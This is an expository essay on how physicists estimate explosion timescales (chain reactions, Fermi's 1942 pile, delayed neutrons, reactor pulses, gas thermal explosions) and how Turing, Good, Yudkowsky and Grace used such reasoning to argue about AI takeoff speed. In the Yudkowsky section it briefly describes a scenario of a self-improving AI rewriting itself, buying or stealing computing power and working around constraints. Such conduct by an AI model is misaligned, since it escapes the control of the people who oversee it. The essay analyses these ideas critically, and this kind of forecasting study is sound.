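# Explosion timescales in physics and their use in predicting technological progress

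## What sets the speed of an explosion, and how the idea reached AI

An explosion is a process that feeds on its own output until something stops it. In a nuclear bomb, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. In an exploding gas, heat speeds up the reaction that produces the heat. Physicists can often estimate how long such a process takes without following it in detail, if they know roughly how much each step multiplies the process, how long a step lasts, and what ends it. Since 1950 mathematicians, economists and AI researchers have applied the same reasoning to machines that help design better machines, and to the growth of populations and economies. It works in these cases only if someone can identify and estimate the same quantities.

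### A quantity divided by its rate of change

The basic tool is the characteristic timescale, the time a process takes to change substantially. Dividing a quantity by its rate of change gives an estimate of this time. A bathtub that holds 150 litres and starts to drain at 10 litres a minute has a characteristic timescale of 15 minutes.

The estimate is rough because the flow weakens as the water gets shallower. An idealised straight-sided tub takes 30 minutes to empty, twice the estimate. But the estimate is still good enough to rule out 15 seconds or 15 hours. Many questions about explosions need no more accuracy than that, because the candidate answers differ by factors of thousands or millions.

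### Chain processes

In a chain process, events cause more events of the same kind, as when one fission sets off others or one patient infects others. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new events that one event causes. The generation time, τ (tau), is the time between an event and the events it causes, or the time for one trip around the feedback loop.

Start with N₀ events. One generation later there are N₀k, then N₀k², and after n generations N₀kⁿ. A stretch of time t has room for t/τ generations, so

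N(t) = N₀ k^(t/τ) = N₀ e^(rt), where r = ln(k)/τ.

Here ln is the natural logarithm and r is the growth rate. The doubling time is the t at which e^(rt) reaches 2:

doubling time = ln(2)/r = τ × ln(2)/ln(k).

Epidemiologists use the same two formulas under other names. Their reproduction number, R₀, is k, and *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, a study of two mosquito-borne viruses, relates it to the growth rate r by R₀ = e^(rT), which is the first formula rearranged. *The effects of local homogeneity assumptions in metapopulation models of infectious disease* describes a simulated epidemic, tuned so that a typical first case infected 2.23 other people, in which the average generation time was about 3.4 days. The logarithm of 2.23 is 0.80, so the growth rate is 0.80/3.4, or about 0.24 a day, and the number of new cases doubles every 2.9 days.

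Changing the inputs one at a time shows what each of them does.

| Multiplication factor k | Generation time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.23 | 3.4 days | doubles every 2.9 days |
| 2.23 | 1.7 days | doubles every 1.5 days |
| 1.01 | 3.4 days | doubles every 237 days |
| 0.9 | 3.4 days | halves every 22 days |
| 0.9 | 1.7 days | halves every 11 days |
| 1.01 | 1 millisecond | doubles every 70 milliseconds |

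Whether the process grows depends only on k. It grows when k is above 1, because ln(k) is then positive, and dies out when k is below 1, in which case a shorter generation time only makes it die out sooner. Halving the generation time makes everything happen twice as fast. The value of k also affects the speed, most of all near the threshold. For k just above 1, ln(k) is nearly equal to k − 1, so a process with k = 1.01 needs about 70 generations to double, which can take less than a tenth of a second or most of a year, depending on the generation time.

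These formulas treat every generation as equally long, a simplification that can matter a good deal. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* reports that the link between k and the growth rate depends strongly on how generation times are spread around their average. Suppose that in the example many infections pass on quickly and a few very late, following an exponential distribution. The growth rate then becomes (k − 1)/τ, or 0.36 a day, and the doubling time drops from 2.9 days to 1.9, because the early infections start multiplying before the late ones occur. *Temporal Course of 2014 Ebola Virus Disease (EVD) Outbreak in West Africa* notes that, for an observed growth rate r and average generation time T, e^(rT) is an upper bound on the reproduction number k however generation times are distributed. For a growing process with a known k and average generation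 time, the simple formula therefore gives the slowest possible growth.

### Growth that keeps its pace and growth that speeds up

In the chain above, an event has the same prospects whether ten events are under way or ten million. The rate of growth of the quantity, A, is then proportional to A itself:

dA/dt = cA, with the solution A = A₀ e^(ct).

This is exponential growth. Dividing A by its rate of change gives 1/c, which stays the same however large A becomes, so the doubling time is also constant.

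Super-exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, can occur when a larger A also improves the conditions for its own growth. The standard case is hyperbolic growth:

dA/dt = cA².

Its characteristic timescale is 1/(cA), which falls as A rises. To solve the equation, divide both sides by A² and integrate from time zero, when the quantity is A₀. The result is

1/A₀ − 1/A = ct, and therefore A = 1/(c(t* − t)), where t* = 1/(cA₀).

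The formula starts from finite values but reaches infinity at the date t*. This happens because 1/A falls in a straight line, so it reaches zero on a definite date, and when 1/A is zero, A is infinite. The same result follows from the doubling times. The first doubling takes half of t*, the next a quarter, and the next an eighth, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity.

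Suppose that two quantities both start at 1 and both grow at first by 10% a year, one exponentially and the other hyperbolically.

| Years elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | infinite |

The exponential and hyperbolic quantities both start with a characteristic timescale of ten years. In that time, the exponential quantity grows by a factor of 2.7, while the hyperbolic one becomes infinite. Their sizes and growth rates in year zero are not enough to tell them apart. That takes a record long enough to show whether the doubling time is shrinking.

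The date of the singularity also depends strongly on the strength of the feedback. Any power of A above 1 in the growth equation produces a singularity, but if growth starts at 10% a year, it arrives in ten years with A² and in a hundred with A^1.1. With a power of exactly 1 it never arrives, so an estimate too imprecise to distinguish 1.0 from 1.1 can hardly be used to predict whether a singularity will happen.

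No real quantity becomes infinite, so a growth law of this kind must stop describing the real system before t*. The system may run out of something, such as fuel or people, or a bottleneck, meaning a necessary input or step that does not speed up with the rest, may slow it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an analysis by the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI-driven progress accelerates if doubling the inputs to research more than doubles the output, since the next doubling then has more than twice as much to draw on. But it also includes time lags in every feedback loop, such as about three months to train a new leading AI system and years to build a chip factory. If each turn of a loop at most doubled capability and needed a new three-month training run, capability could not double faster than every three months, and hyperbolic growth would slow to exponential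 growth. Forethought expects the lags to shrink as technology improves, and some improvements made after training take much less time, so three months is an estimate of today's delay, not a physical limit.

### Five questions

Anyone who wants to put a time on a predicted explosion must therefore answer five questions first. The simulated epidemic gives an example of each answer.

1. What grows? The number of people newly infected.
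2. How much does each cycle add? Each case leads to 2.23 more.
3. How long does a cycle take? About 3.4 days.
4. What stops it? The virus runs out of people to infect. If everyone mixed evenly, k would fall to 1 once about 55% of the population had caught the disease, and new cases would decline from then on.
5. Which outside process is it fast or slow compared with? At one doubling every 2.9 days, a single daily case becomes a million in about two months, if nothing has slowed the spread by then. That is fast compared with developing a vaccine and slow compared with closing a school.

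"Explosive" means little without a timescale for comparison, though people tend to leave it out. A fire that crosses a forest in a day is explosive by a forester's standards but very slow by an engine designer's. In technology, the usual comparison is with how quickly people can notice a change and respond to it.

### Turing's atomic pile

The comparison between chain reactions and thinking machines goes back at least to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing was answering an objection he took from Ada Lovelace's 1842 memoir on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. The objection was that the machine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. On that view, Turing wrote, a person injects an idea into the machine, which responds and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer.

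He then used another analogy, the atomic pile, which was the name at the time for a nuclear reactor. The first had run in 1942. A neutron that enters a pile of less than critical size causes a disturbance that dies away. If the pile is large enough, the disturbance will very likely grow until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A smallish proportion were "supercritical", and an idea presented to one of these could produce a whole theory made of secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas. Animal minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, and left the question open.

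The average number of ideas that one idea provokes is a multiplication factor in the strict sense, with a threshold of 1, as in a reactor. But Turing gave no generation time, so the analogy does not set a speed. A supercritical mind might take a minute or a decade to work out its theory. The analogy also describes growth in the ideas inside one mind, not in the mind's power. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing expected that machines would soon help write their own programs and predict the effects of changes in their own structure. This is close to the later notion of self-improvement, but he did not connect it with the pile. He described the comparison as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief", not as a convincing argument.

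The paper does forecast when machines would reach a particular ability. Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell machine from human by typed questions, so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes. His estimate of the programming work included no feedback. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, he calculated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job. He wanted a quicker method, and proposed building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it. He also observed that parts of the machines of 1950 worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He treated this ratio as a margin of safety in case the machines lost speed in other ways, though it could also have been a starting point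 for estimating the speed of a chain of ideas.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good wrote about machines that design machines instead of ideas that provoke ideas. In his references, he traced the idea to a book review he published in 1951, and he presented it in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. In the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he supposed that a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could work on designing a better one. At that point, he wrote, an "explosion" would clearly occur, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology.

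Good's version keeps the reactor analogy. He thought that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near "the critical size". If so, he reasoned, the world would go from having no very good machines to having large numbers of superb ones after only "a very short transition period". He wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. This is a sensible answer to the fifth question, since it compares the speed of the explosion with the speed of human adjustment. But Good gave no number for "very short", and a critical size does not by itself make a transition short. Growth is slowest just above the threshold, as the row for k = 1.01 and 3.4 days shows. His conclusion also requires either a factor that jumps well past 1 or a very short generation time, and he argued for neither.

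Good came closest to giving a speed three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), which opens with Turing's paper. He began with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He suggested that one could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a little more. People would educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", and fields such as medicine would make "giant strides every month".

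The figure of a month describes the benefits to medicine, not the time between one machine and the next. That time would have to include educating the machine and designing and building its successor, and Good estimated none of these. He thought the process might stop if machine intelligence had a ceiling, which he considered unlikely, or if brains above a certain size were impossible to organise. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them.

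Good (1965) famously stated the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

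Good's 1965 passages on the explosion give a date but no speed. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. His earlier guesses also gave only dates. In the 1959 text he allowed 13 to 30 years for a really useful artificial brain, and in the 1962 essay he named 1978. The 1965 paper uses the reactor comparison in a different part of the argument. Its "cerebral atomic reactor" is the human brain, where Good supposed that a central region damps the activity of the cortex so that one group of nerve cells does not set off all the rest. He expected computers to become perhaps a million times faster than the brain in pulses per second, but he used this figure to discuss how many parts of the machine would have to work at once, and never to estimate how long each generation of machines would take.

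Good's 1965 argument doesn't specify the size of each improvement or the length of each design cycle, so it doesn't settle how fast an explosion would be, or even whether there would be one. Each machine could design a better one forever with little total progress. If the first redesign brings a gain of 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Even with steady gains of 50% per generation, the speed depends on the cycle length. Capability doubles every 1.7 years if a generation takes a year, and every 12 days if it takes a week. Good's reasoning fits both cases, which left room for later forecasts as wide as one from 2008, that AI would take off in under a week or over a century.

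## The first nuclear reactor, 1942

Turing and Good both compared thinking machines to a nuclear reactor, but neither gave the numbers that determine how fast a reaction grows. Physicists had measured those numbers by the time the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, ran on the afternoon of 2 December 1942 in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, predicted the size at which the pile would sustain a reaction, and he had good reason to expect the reaction to grow slowly. Writers on AI have since used the experiment as a model for the start of an intelligence explosion.

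### How Fermi predicted the critical layer

The pile was a stack of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium and uranium oxide set among them in a lattice. A uranium nucleus that splits releases two or three fast neutrons. Graphite slows them down, which makes them much more likely to split another nucleus. Impurities absorb some neutrons, and others escape through the surface. A larger pile has less surface for its volume, so the multiplication factor k, here the average number of new fissions each fission causes, rose with every layer the crew added.

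The crew could track k as it rose because uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously. When k is below 1, each of these neutrons starts a chain that dies out. The chain has on average 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) members, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. The number of neutrons in the pile therefore rises steeply as k approaches 1, while its reciprocal falls towards zero. The rise follows the same hyperbolic curve as before, but plotted against layers of brick instead of years.

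Every night the crew left an indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) lists the results. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius, in centimetres, by the activity of the foil. This ratio fell steadily, whereas it would have stayed constant if the lattice had been just good enough to reach k = 1 at infinite size.

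| Layers | Foil activity (counts a minute) | Radius squared ÷ activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | grows without limit | – |

A straight line through the ratios for layers 36 and 45 reaches zero at layer 53, while a line through the ratios for layers 51 and 54 reaches zero just before layer 56, where Fermi put the critical point. The crew built one more layer and stopped. Late in construction, they kept strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, in slots in the pile and removed them once a day to make the measurement.

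The prediction relied more on these readings than on theory. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the U.S. government's official account of the atomic bomb project, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. Fermi concluded that the estimates of k from tests on smaller piles were too low by 0.003 or 0.004. That error is at least five times the amount by which the finished pile's k exceeded 1, so a forecast based on those tests alone would have been far off about which layer would make the pile critical.

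### The run of 2 December

The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) describes the day from interviews with people who were there. At 10:37 a.m. the physicist George Weil pulled the last control rod out until 13 feet of it remained in the pile. The counters clicked faster, and Fermi pointed to the place on the chart where the pen would level off. The pen leveled off there, as it should when k is below 1 and every chain dies out. Weil withdrew the rod step by step, and Fermi correctly predicted each new level. Just after 11:35 an automatic safety rod dropped into the pile because someone had set its trigger too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

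At 3:25 p.m. (the official time is now 3:36), Weil pulled the rod out another foot. Fermi said that this time the curve would keep climbing. Over the next few minutes he calculated the rate of increase several times on a slide rule, found that it was constant, and announced that the reaction was self-sustaining. At 3:53 he had the emergency rod put back. The pile had reached about half a watt.

Fermi wrote that with all the cadmium removed from the pile, k was 1.0006 and the neutron intensity doubled about every minute. He also gave a "relaxation time" of about two minutes. This term normally means the time for a change by a factor of e, or about 2.7, which would imply a doubling every 83 seconds, roughly consistent with his other figure. The usual account gives the same k but says the intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. That doubling time may come from the U.S. government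 report, which explained the relaxation time as the time for the intensity to double.

A doubling every two minutes is also inconsistent with the 28-minute run. Fourteen doublings multiply the intensity by about 16,000, so a run that ended at half a watt would have started at about 30 millionths of a watt. By Fermi's conversion from foil activity to power, that starting level is about 130 counts a minute, which the unfinished pile had already passed by layer 25. The growth was probably slower. For one of the control strips, Fermi gives a relaxation time of about four hours when the strip is one centimetre past the critical position, and the time is inversely proportional to that distance. Weil's last pull was 30 centimetres. If his rod worked the same way, the relaxation time that afternoon was at least eight minutes.

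### Prompt and delayed neutrons

The generation time can be calculated from the doubling time. With k = 1.0006, a doubling takes ln(2)/ln(1.0006), or about 1,155 generations. If the doubling time is one minute, each generation lasts 0.05 seconds, and if it is two minutes, each lasts 0.1 seconds.

A neutron in a graphite pile lasts only about a thousandth of a second before a nucleus absorbs it. *Changes in Reactor Power with time*, a set of lecture slides on reactor physics, uses the same figure. With generations that short, the power of Fermi's pile would have doubled every 1.2 seconds and grown a millionfold in 23 seconds, but it actually grew 50 to 100 times more slowly.

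Fewer than one neutron in a hundred account for the difference. Most neutrons fly out at the moment of fission, and physicists call these prompt neutrons. The rest are delayed neutrons. They come from fragments of the split nucleus, some of which decay radioactively after a while and throw out a neutron when they do. The delay ranges from a fraction of a second to more than a minute. *Changes in Reactor Power with time* puts the delayed share at 0.65% and the average delay at 13 seconds, so the average generation time is

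0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 = 0.085 seconds,

which is within the range that Fermi's figures imply. The delayed neutrons contribute almost 99% of this average.

The generation time of 0.085 seconds is an average over prompt neutrons, which take much less time, and delayed neutrons, which take much more. For prompt neutrons alone, the multiplication factor of Fermi's pile was 1.0006 × 0.9935, or 0.994, so a chain of them died out within a fraction of a second, after about 170 neutrons on average. Those 170 also led to about 1.1 delayed neutrons, which started new chains some 13 seconds later. From one chain to the next, the pile therefore had a multiplication factor of 1.1 and a generation time of 13 seconds, and its neutron population doubled in about 95 seconds. Treating the delayed neutrons as six groups, each with its own delay, reduces this to 77 seconds, because neutrons with shorter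 delays start multiplying sooner, as early infections do in an epidemic. The corresponding relaxation time is 111 seconds, close to Fermi's two minutes.

Physicists knew about delayed neutrons before they built the pile. The International Atomic Energy Agency credits R. Roberts, R. Meyer and P. Wang with discovering them early in 1939. In a May 1942 report quoted in the U.S. government account, Snell, Nedzel and Ibser described how they had measured them. They used a cyclotron, a particle accelerator, to bombard 106 pounds of uranium oxide with neutrons, then switched it off and photographed the dials of a neutron counter as the count fell. After the strongest bombardments they could follow the decay for 13 minutes. About 1% of the neutrons, somewhat more than the modern figure, arrived at least a hundredth of a second late. This was enough to show that an operator could move a rod by hand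 fast enough to control a reactor.

### When prompt neutrons are enough

A slow step limits the speed of a process only while the process depends on it. Once k reaches 1/0.9935, or about 1.0065, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, a condition called prompt criticality. Above that point, delayed neutrons are still emitted but no longer limit how fast the reaction grows.

The table gives the doubling time for a reactor with a neutron lifetime of a thousandth of a second. The calculation uses the same six groups of delayed neutrons and assumes no heating.

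| k | k from prompt neutrons alone | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 0.994 | 77 seconds |
| 1.003 | 0.996 | 5.5 seconds |
| 1.0065 | 1.000 | 0.6 seconds |
| 1.013 | 1.006 | 0.1 seconds |

Between the first row and the last, k rises by a little over 1% and the doubling time falls by a factor of about 750. If the generation time had stayed the same, the doubling time would have fallen only about 22-fold, in line with the growth in k − 1. The remaining factor of 35 comes from the change from a loop that takes seconds to one that takes a millisecond.

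SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, crossed the threshold in 1961 when a worker pulled the central control rod out about 20 inches during maintenance. Investigators estimated that this one movement raised k by 2.4%, well above the 0.7% share of neutrons that were delayed. The power then grew by a factor of e every 4 milliseconds. Water in the core flashed into steam, the reactor vessel jumped nine feet, and all three men present died.

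### How heating ends a pulse

Operators of some research reactors cross the threshold on purpose. The TRIGA, for example, has fuel that can take a short, violent pulse of power without damage. IAEA training material gives an example in which k exceeds 1 by 0.012 and a neutron lives for 60 millionths of a second. If every neutron were prompt, the power would grow by a factor of e every 0.005 seconds, or about 500 million times in a tenth of a second. Leaving out the 0.7% of neutrons that come too late to matter reduces the excess to about 0.005 and lengthens the time for each factor of e to 0.012 seconds, still much too short for anyone to push in a rod.

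The pulse ends because the fuel gets hot. TRIGA fuel contains its own moderator, zirconium hydride, whose hydrogen slows the neutrons down. Hot hydride does this less well, so fewer neutrons cause fissions. Hot uranium also captures more neutrons without splitting. Both effects lower k, and they act immediately because the heat appears inside the fuel.

A simple model is enough to show the shape of the pulse. Let x₀ be the initial excess of the prompt multiplication factor over 1, l the neutron lifetime, P the power and E the heat released so far. Suppose that each unit of heat lowers the excess by a. Then

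dP/dt = (x₀ − aE)P/l.

Power is the rate at which heat appears, so dE/dt = P. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dP/dE = (x₀ − aE)/l, and therefore

P = (x₀E − aE²/2)/l.

The power peaks when E = x₀/a, at which point the heat has cancelled the whole excess and the prompt factor is exactly 1. The reactor is then heating fastest, so the factor keeps falling below 1 and the power drops as steeply as it rose, reaching zero when E = 2x₀/a. With the numbers above, the power stays over half its peak for about 0.04 seconds. A weak reaction carried by delayed neutrons can linger, but the control rods have plenty of time to deal with it.

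The total heat, 2x₀/a, doesn't depend on the neutron lifetime l. Halving l would make the pulse twice as fast and its peak twice as high without changing the energy released. The uranium doesn't run out, since a pulse uses only a tiny fraction of it.

This brake depends on the design. In the type of power reactor that *Changes in Reactor Power with time* covers, hotter fuel lowers k, but boiling away all the coolant would raise k by about 0.010, more than enough to take the reactor from k = 1 to prompt criticality. Such a reactor needs automatic shutdown systems that act before the coolant boils away.

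### Yudkowsky's use of the pile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long argued that AI could improve itself very fast, used the pile as an example in that argument in a blog post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He was looking for processes that make progress jump, and one was the cycle, in which the output of a repeatable step becomes its input. A cycle can change suddenly even though it repeats the same step. Adding one more layer of bricks, or pulling a control rod out another foot, can take k from 0.9994 to 1.0006, which completely changes the outcome. Yudkowsky wrote that Fermi would have put students at the University of Chicago in danger if he had assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56.

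He is right about the outcome. At k = 0.9994 the intensity levels off, and at 1.0006 it grows until something stops it. But the speed changes gradually around k = 1. Fermi found that the intensity takes a long time to settle when k is just below 1 and rises slowly when k is just above it, so for the first minute or so the two piles would look much the same. The sharp increase in speed comes at prompt criticality. One layer past the critical point gave Fermi an excess of 0.0006, and at that rate he would have needed about ten more layers to get there. Careless builders would still have been in danger much earlier, because an intensity that doubles every 77 seconds grows a millionfold in 26 minutes, though they would have had those minutes to notice.

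*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a longer technical report, does include the delayed neutrons. It points out that the pile's k was below 1 for prompt neutrons alone, and that the reaction rate in a pile with k = 1.0006 for prompt neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. That doubling time assumes a neutron lifetime of about a ten-thousandth of a second. In graphite it would be closer to one second, which makes little difference to the argument.

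The report then uses the distinction to sort views about self-improving AI into three scenarios:

- In the "fizzle", k is below 1. Each further gain in ability costs exponentially more computation, so an AI that invests its work in improving itself soon gets almost nothing back.
- In the "combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI speeds up the world economy gradually, as a growing part of a research effort spread over billions of people. The economy might come to double every month to every year, which would leave people some chance to react.
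- In the "explosion", k is well above 1 for the prompt steps alone. An AI can rewrite its own software, or buy or steal more computing power, without first waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

This is a better use of the reactor analogy than the 2008 one because it includes the generation time as well as the multiplication factor. Chip factories correspond to the delayed neutrons. They limit the pace of progress only if the faster steps can't sustain it by themselves. A long list of delays in AI development is therefore weak evidence for a slow takeoff until someone has estimated k for the loop that avoids them. Yudkowsky had no such estimate, and said that people didn't understand how intelligence works well enough to make a forecast as precise as Fermi's. He hoped only to settle coarser questions, such as whether k would exceed 1.

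Yudkowsky also noted limits to the comparison. In a footnote to the 2013 report, he wrote that he intended no argument by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. An AI with a goal might work around whatever was holding it back, whereas uranium bricks don't push a control rod back out. In the 2008 post, he conceded the more basic difference that fissions are all alike, while discoveries are all different and can't be counted in a common unit. A programmer can't, for example, apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He therefore didn't expect an AI to show the smooth exponential growth of a pile, but he thought one might still ask what its average multiplication factor was, if its progress was viewed broadly enough.

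That average is harder to use for discoveries than for a pile. In a pile, k is an average over enormous numbers of identical events, and it stays constant unless somebody moves a rod or the fuel heats up. An average over a few dozen unlike discoveries could be dominated by one of them. It would also drift if later discoveries were harder to make than earlier ones, as they have been in computer chips.

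Yudkowsky was then debating the economist Robin Hanson, who considered a sudden takeoff unlikely. A reader called Tyrrell objected in the comments that the story didn't show which of them was in Fermi's position. Tyrrell wrote that Fermi had used a strong model to make a precise prediction that would have surprised people without one. He thought Hanson could claim the same, since Hanson was applying established economic theory. He compared Yudkowsky to someone warning Fermi that an unforeseen event at layer 32 might invalidate his calculations, without identifying an error in them.

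Another reader replied that Fermi had described a mechanism and tested its predictions, while Hanson had drawn a rough line through a handful of historical events, and that line would fit many futures. The reader conceded that Yudkowsky hadn't produced a mathematical model either. A third thought the question of who was Fermi missed the point, which was that shortly before a takeoff, researchers might still be unsure whether it would take months or decades.

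The story does not support Yudkowsky's side, for the reason Tyrrell gave, and the reply shows that it does not put Hanson in Fermi's place either. Fermi's advantage was his measurements. His group had tested thirty smaller piles, other physicists had timed the delayed neutrons seven months earlier, and his foil readings moved towards the critical point for weeks before he reached it. In 2008 neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had a comparable series of measurements for AI.

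### A fast reaction and a fast technology

People sometimes take a different lesson from nuclear physics, that AI could arrive as abruptly as nuclear weapons did. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, separates this idea from Yudkowsky's in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015). Grace notes that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 about 5 million times. This was one of the sharpest jumps in the history of technology, but Yudkowsky was writing about a different jump, the change in a single pile as it passes its critical size.

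Grace points out that older explosives also worked by chain reactions, so the chain reaction can't explain why nuclear explosives were so much stronger. They were stronger because of their energy source. A uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts when it splits, while a molecule of TNT, which weighs about as much as a uranium atom, releases roughly ten. There is no useful energy source in between, so the first nuclear weapons were bound to be far stronger than the chemical weapons before them. Grace sees no obvious counterpart to this gap in AI.

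She considers whether the two jumps might be connected because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, which may be why nobody made weak nuclear explosives first. This minimum can explain only a very small part of the jump. Scientists discovered fission only in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion, so even gradual improvement over that period would have amounted to about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

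The reactor figures support her distinction between speed and size. Fermi's pile sustained a nuclear chain reaction but produced only half a watt, and in a TRIGA the neutron lifetime affects how quickly the energy comes out but not how much. The speed of the reaction also did not predict the pace of the work around it. Four years passed between the discovery of fission and the first pile, and the crew had to machine 40,000 graphite bricks to build it.

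The speed of the feedback loop is harder to separate from the speed of development for AI than for uranium. A faster chain reaction didn't speed up nuclear engineering, because people did the engineering. If AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, the feedback loop is itself the development of the technology, so a fast loop would mean fast development. Grace's argument therefore rules out using the history of nuclear weapons as evidence that AI will arrive abruptly, but it leaves open how fast such a loop would run.

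## A gas that heats itself until it explodes

Fermi's pile had a threshold because each fission had to cause at least one more. A gas in a closed vessel can also have a threshold, but it depends on the balance between heating and cooling. Suppose the gas reacts slowly and gives off heat. The heat speeds up the reaction, which then gives off heat faster, while the walls of the vessel carry heat away. If the walls can remove heat as fast as the reaction produces it, the gas settles at a temperature slightly above theirs and reacts quietly until the fuel is gone. If they can't, the gas explodes without a spark or flame.

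The chemist Nikolai Semenov and his student David Frank-Kamenetskii worked out the theory in the Soviet Union, mostly in the 1930s. In his Nobel lecture, *Some problems relating to chain reactions and to the theory of combustion*, Semenov (1956) explained that the ignition temperature depends on the density of the mixture and on how fast the vessel loses heat, as well as on the substance. Some chemists had assumed that every substance had a fixed ignition temperature.

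### The heating time and the cooling time

By Arrhenius's law, the rate of a reaction is proportional to e^(−E/RT), where T is the absolute temperature, R is the gas constant and E is the activation energy, the energy barrier that molecules must cross to react. If the walls are at temperature T₀, a small rise of

ΔT = RT₀²/E

multiplies the rate by about e, or 2.7. For walls at 227°C (500 kelvin) and an activation energy of 150 kilojoules per mole, ΔT is 14°C. It is convenient to measure the temperature of the gas in these steps, so let θ = (T − T₀)/ΔT. The reaction then runs e^θ times as fast as it would at the temperature of the walls.

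The gas has two characteristic timescales. The heating time, t_h, is how long the reaction would take to warm the gas by one step if it kept its initial rate and no heat escaped. The cooling time, t_c, is roughly how long the gas takes to lose its extra heat to the walls. *Thermo-kinetic explosions* (Cartwright, 2020), a review of gas explosions, gives formulas for both from measurable quantities such as the heat capacity of the gas and the heat of the reaction.

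Semenov treated the case in which the gas mixes so well that its temperature is the same everywhere. Its temperature then changes at the rate

dθ/dt = e^θ/t_h − θ/t_c.

The first term is heating and the second is cooling. The gas can settle down only if the two are equal at some temperature, which requires

θe^(−θ) = t_c/t_h.

The left side is zero when θ is zero, rises to a maximum of 1/e, or about 0.37, at θ = 1, and then falls. If t_c/t_h is above 0.37, heating exceeds cooling at every temperature, and the gas explodes. Below 0.37 there are two balance points, and a gas that starts at the temperature of the walls stops warming at the cooler one. It never gets more than one step (14°C in the example) hotter than the walls.

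Frank-Kamenetskii treated a gas at rest, which loses heat only by conduction and is therefore hottest in the middle. The cooling time is then l²/κ, where l is the size of the vessel and κ is the thermal diffusivity of the gas, a measure of how fast heat spreads through it. The ratio of the two times is now

δ = t_c/t_h = l²/(κt_h).

Heating and cooling must balance at every point in the vessel, not just on average. For a long cylinder, with the distance r from the axis running from 0 to 1 at the wall, the condition is

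(1/r) d/dr(r dθ/dr) + δe^θ = 0, with θ = 0 at r = 1.

Its solutions have the form

θ = 2 ln[(1 + b)/(1 + br²)], where δ = 8b/(1 + b)²

and b is a positive constant. The expression for δ is largest when b = 1, where it equals 2. No choice of b gives a larger δ, so a cylinder with δ above 2 has no steady state. According to Guo and Gordon (2026), in *On shifting the thermal explosion threshold by a vortical flow*, the temperature in this model settles down whenever a steady state exists and otherwise becomes infinite in a finite time.

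Other shapes have other critical values. *Thermal explosions and the disappearance of criticality at small activation energies* (Gray, Boddington and Robinson, 1979) credits the three values in the table to Frank-Kamenetskii's 1938 work. The last two columns apply these values to the example gas, which has a heating time of 10 seconds and a diffusivity of 0.4 square centimetres a second, roughly that of hot air.

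| Shape | Size l | Critical δ | Critical size | Hottest steady centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat slab | half the thickness | 0.88 | 1.9 cm | 16°C above the walls |
| Long cylinder | radius | 2.00 | 2.8 cm | 19°C above the walls |
| Sphere | radius | 3.32 | 3.6 cm | 22°C above the walls |

A sphere can be larger than a slab without exploding because it has three times as much wall per unit of gas. A cube falls between the two. In *Calculation of critical parameters for spontaneous combustion for some complex geometries*, Luo, Liang and colleagues list its critical value as 2.52, where l is half the cube's side.

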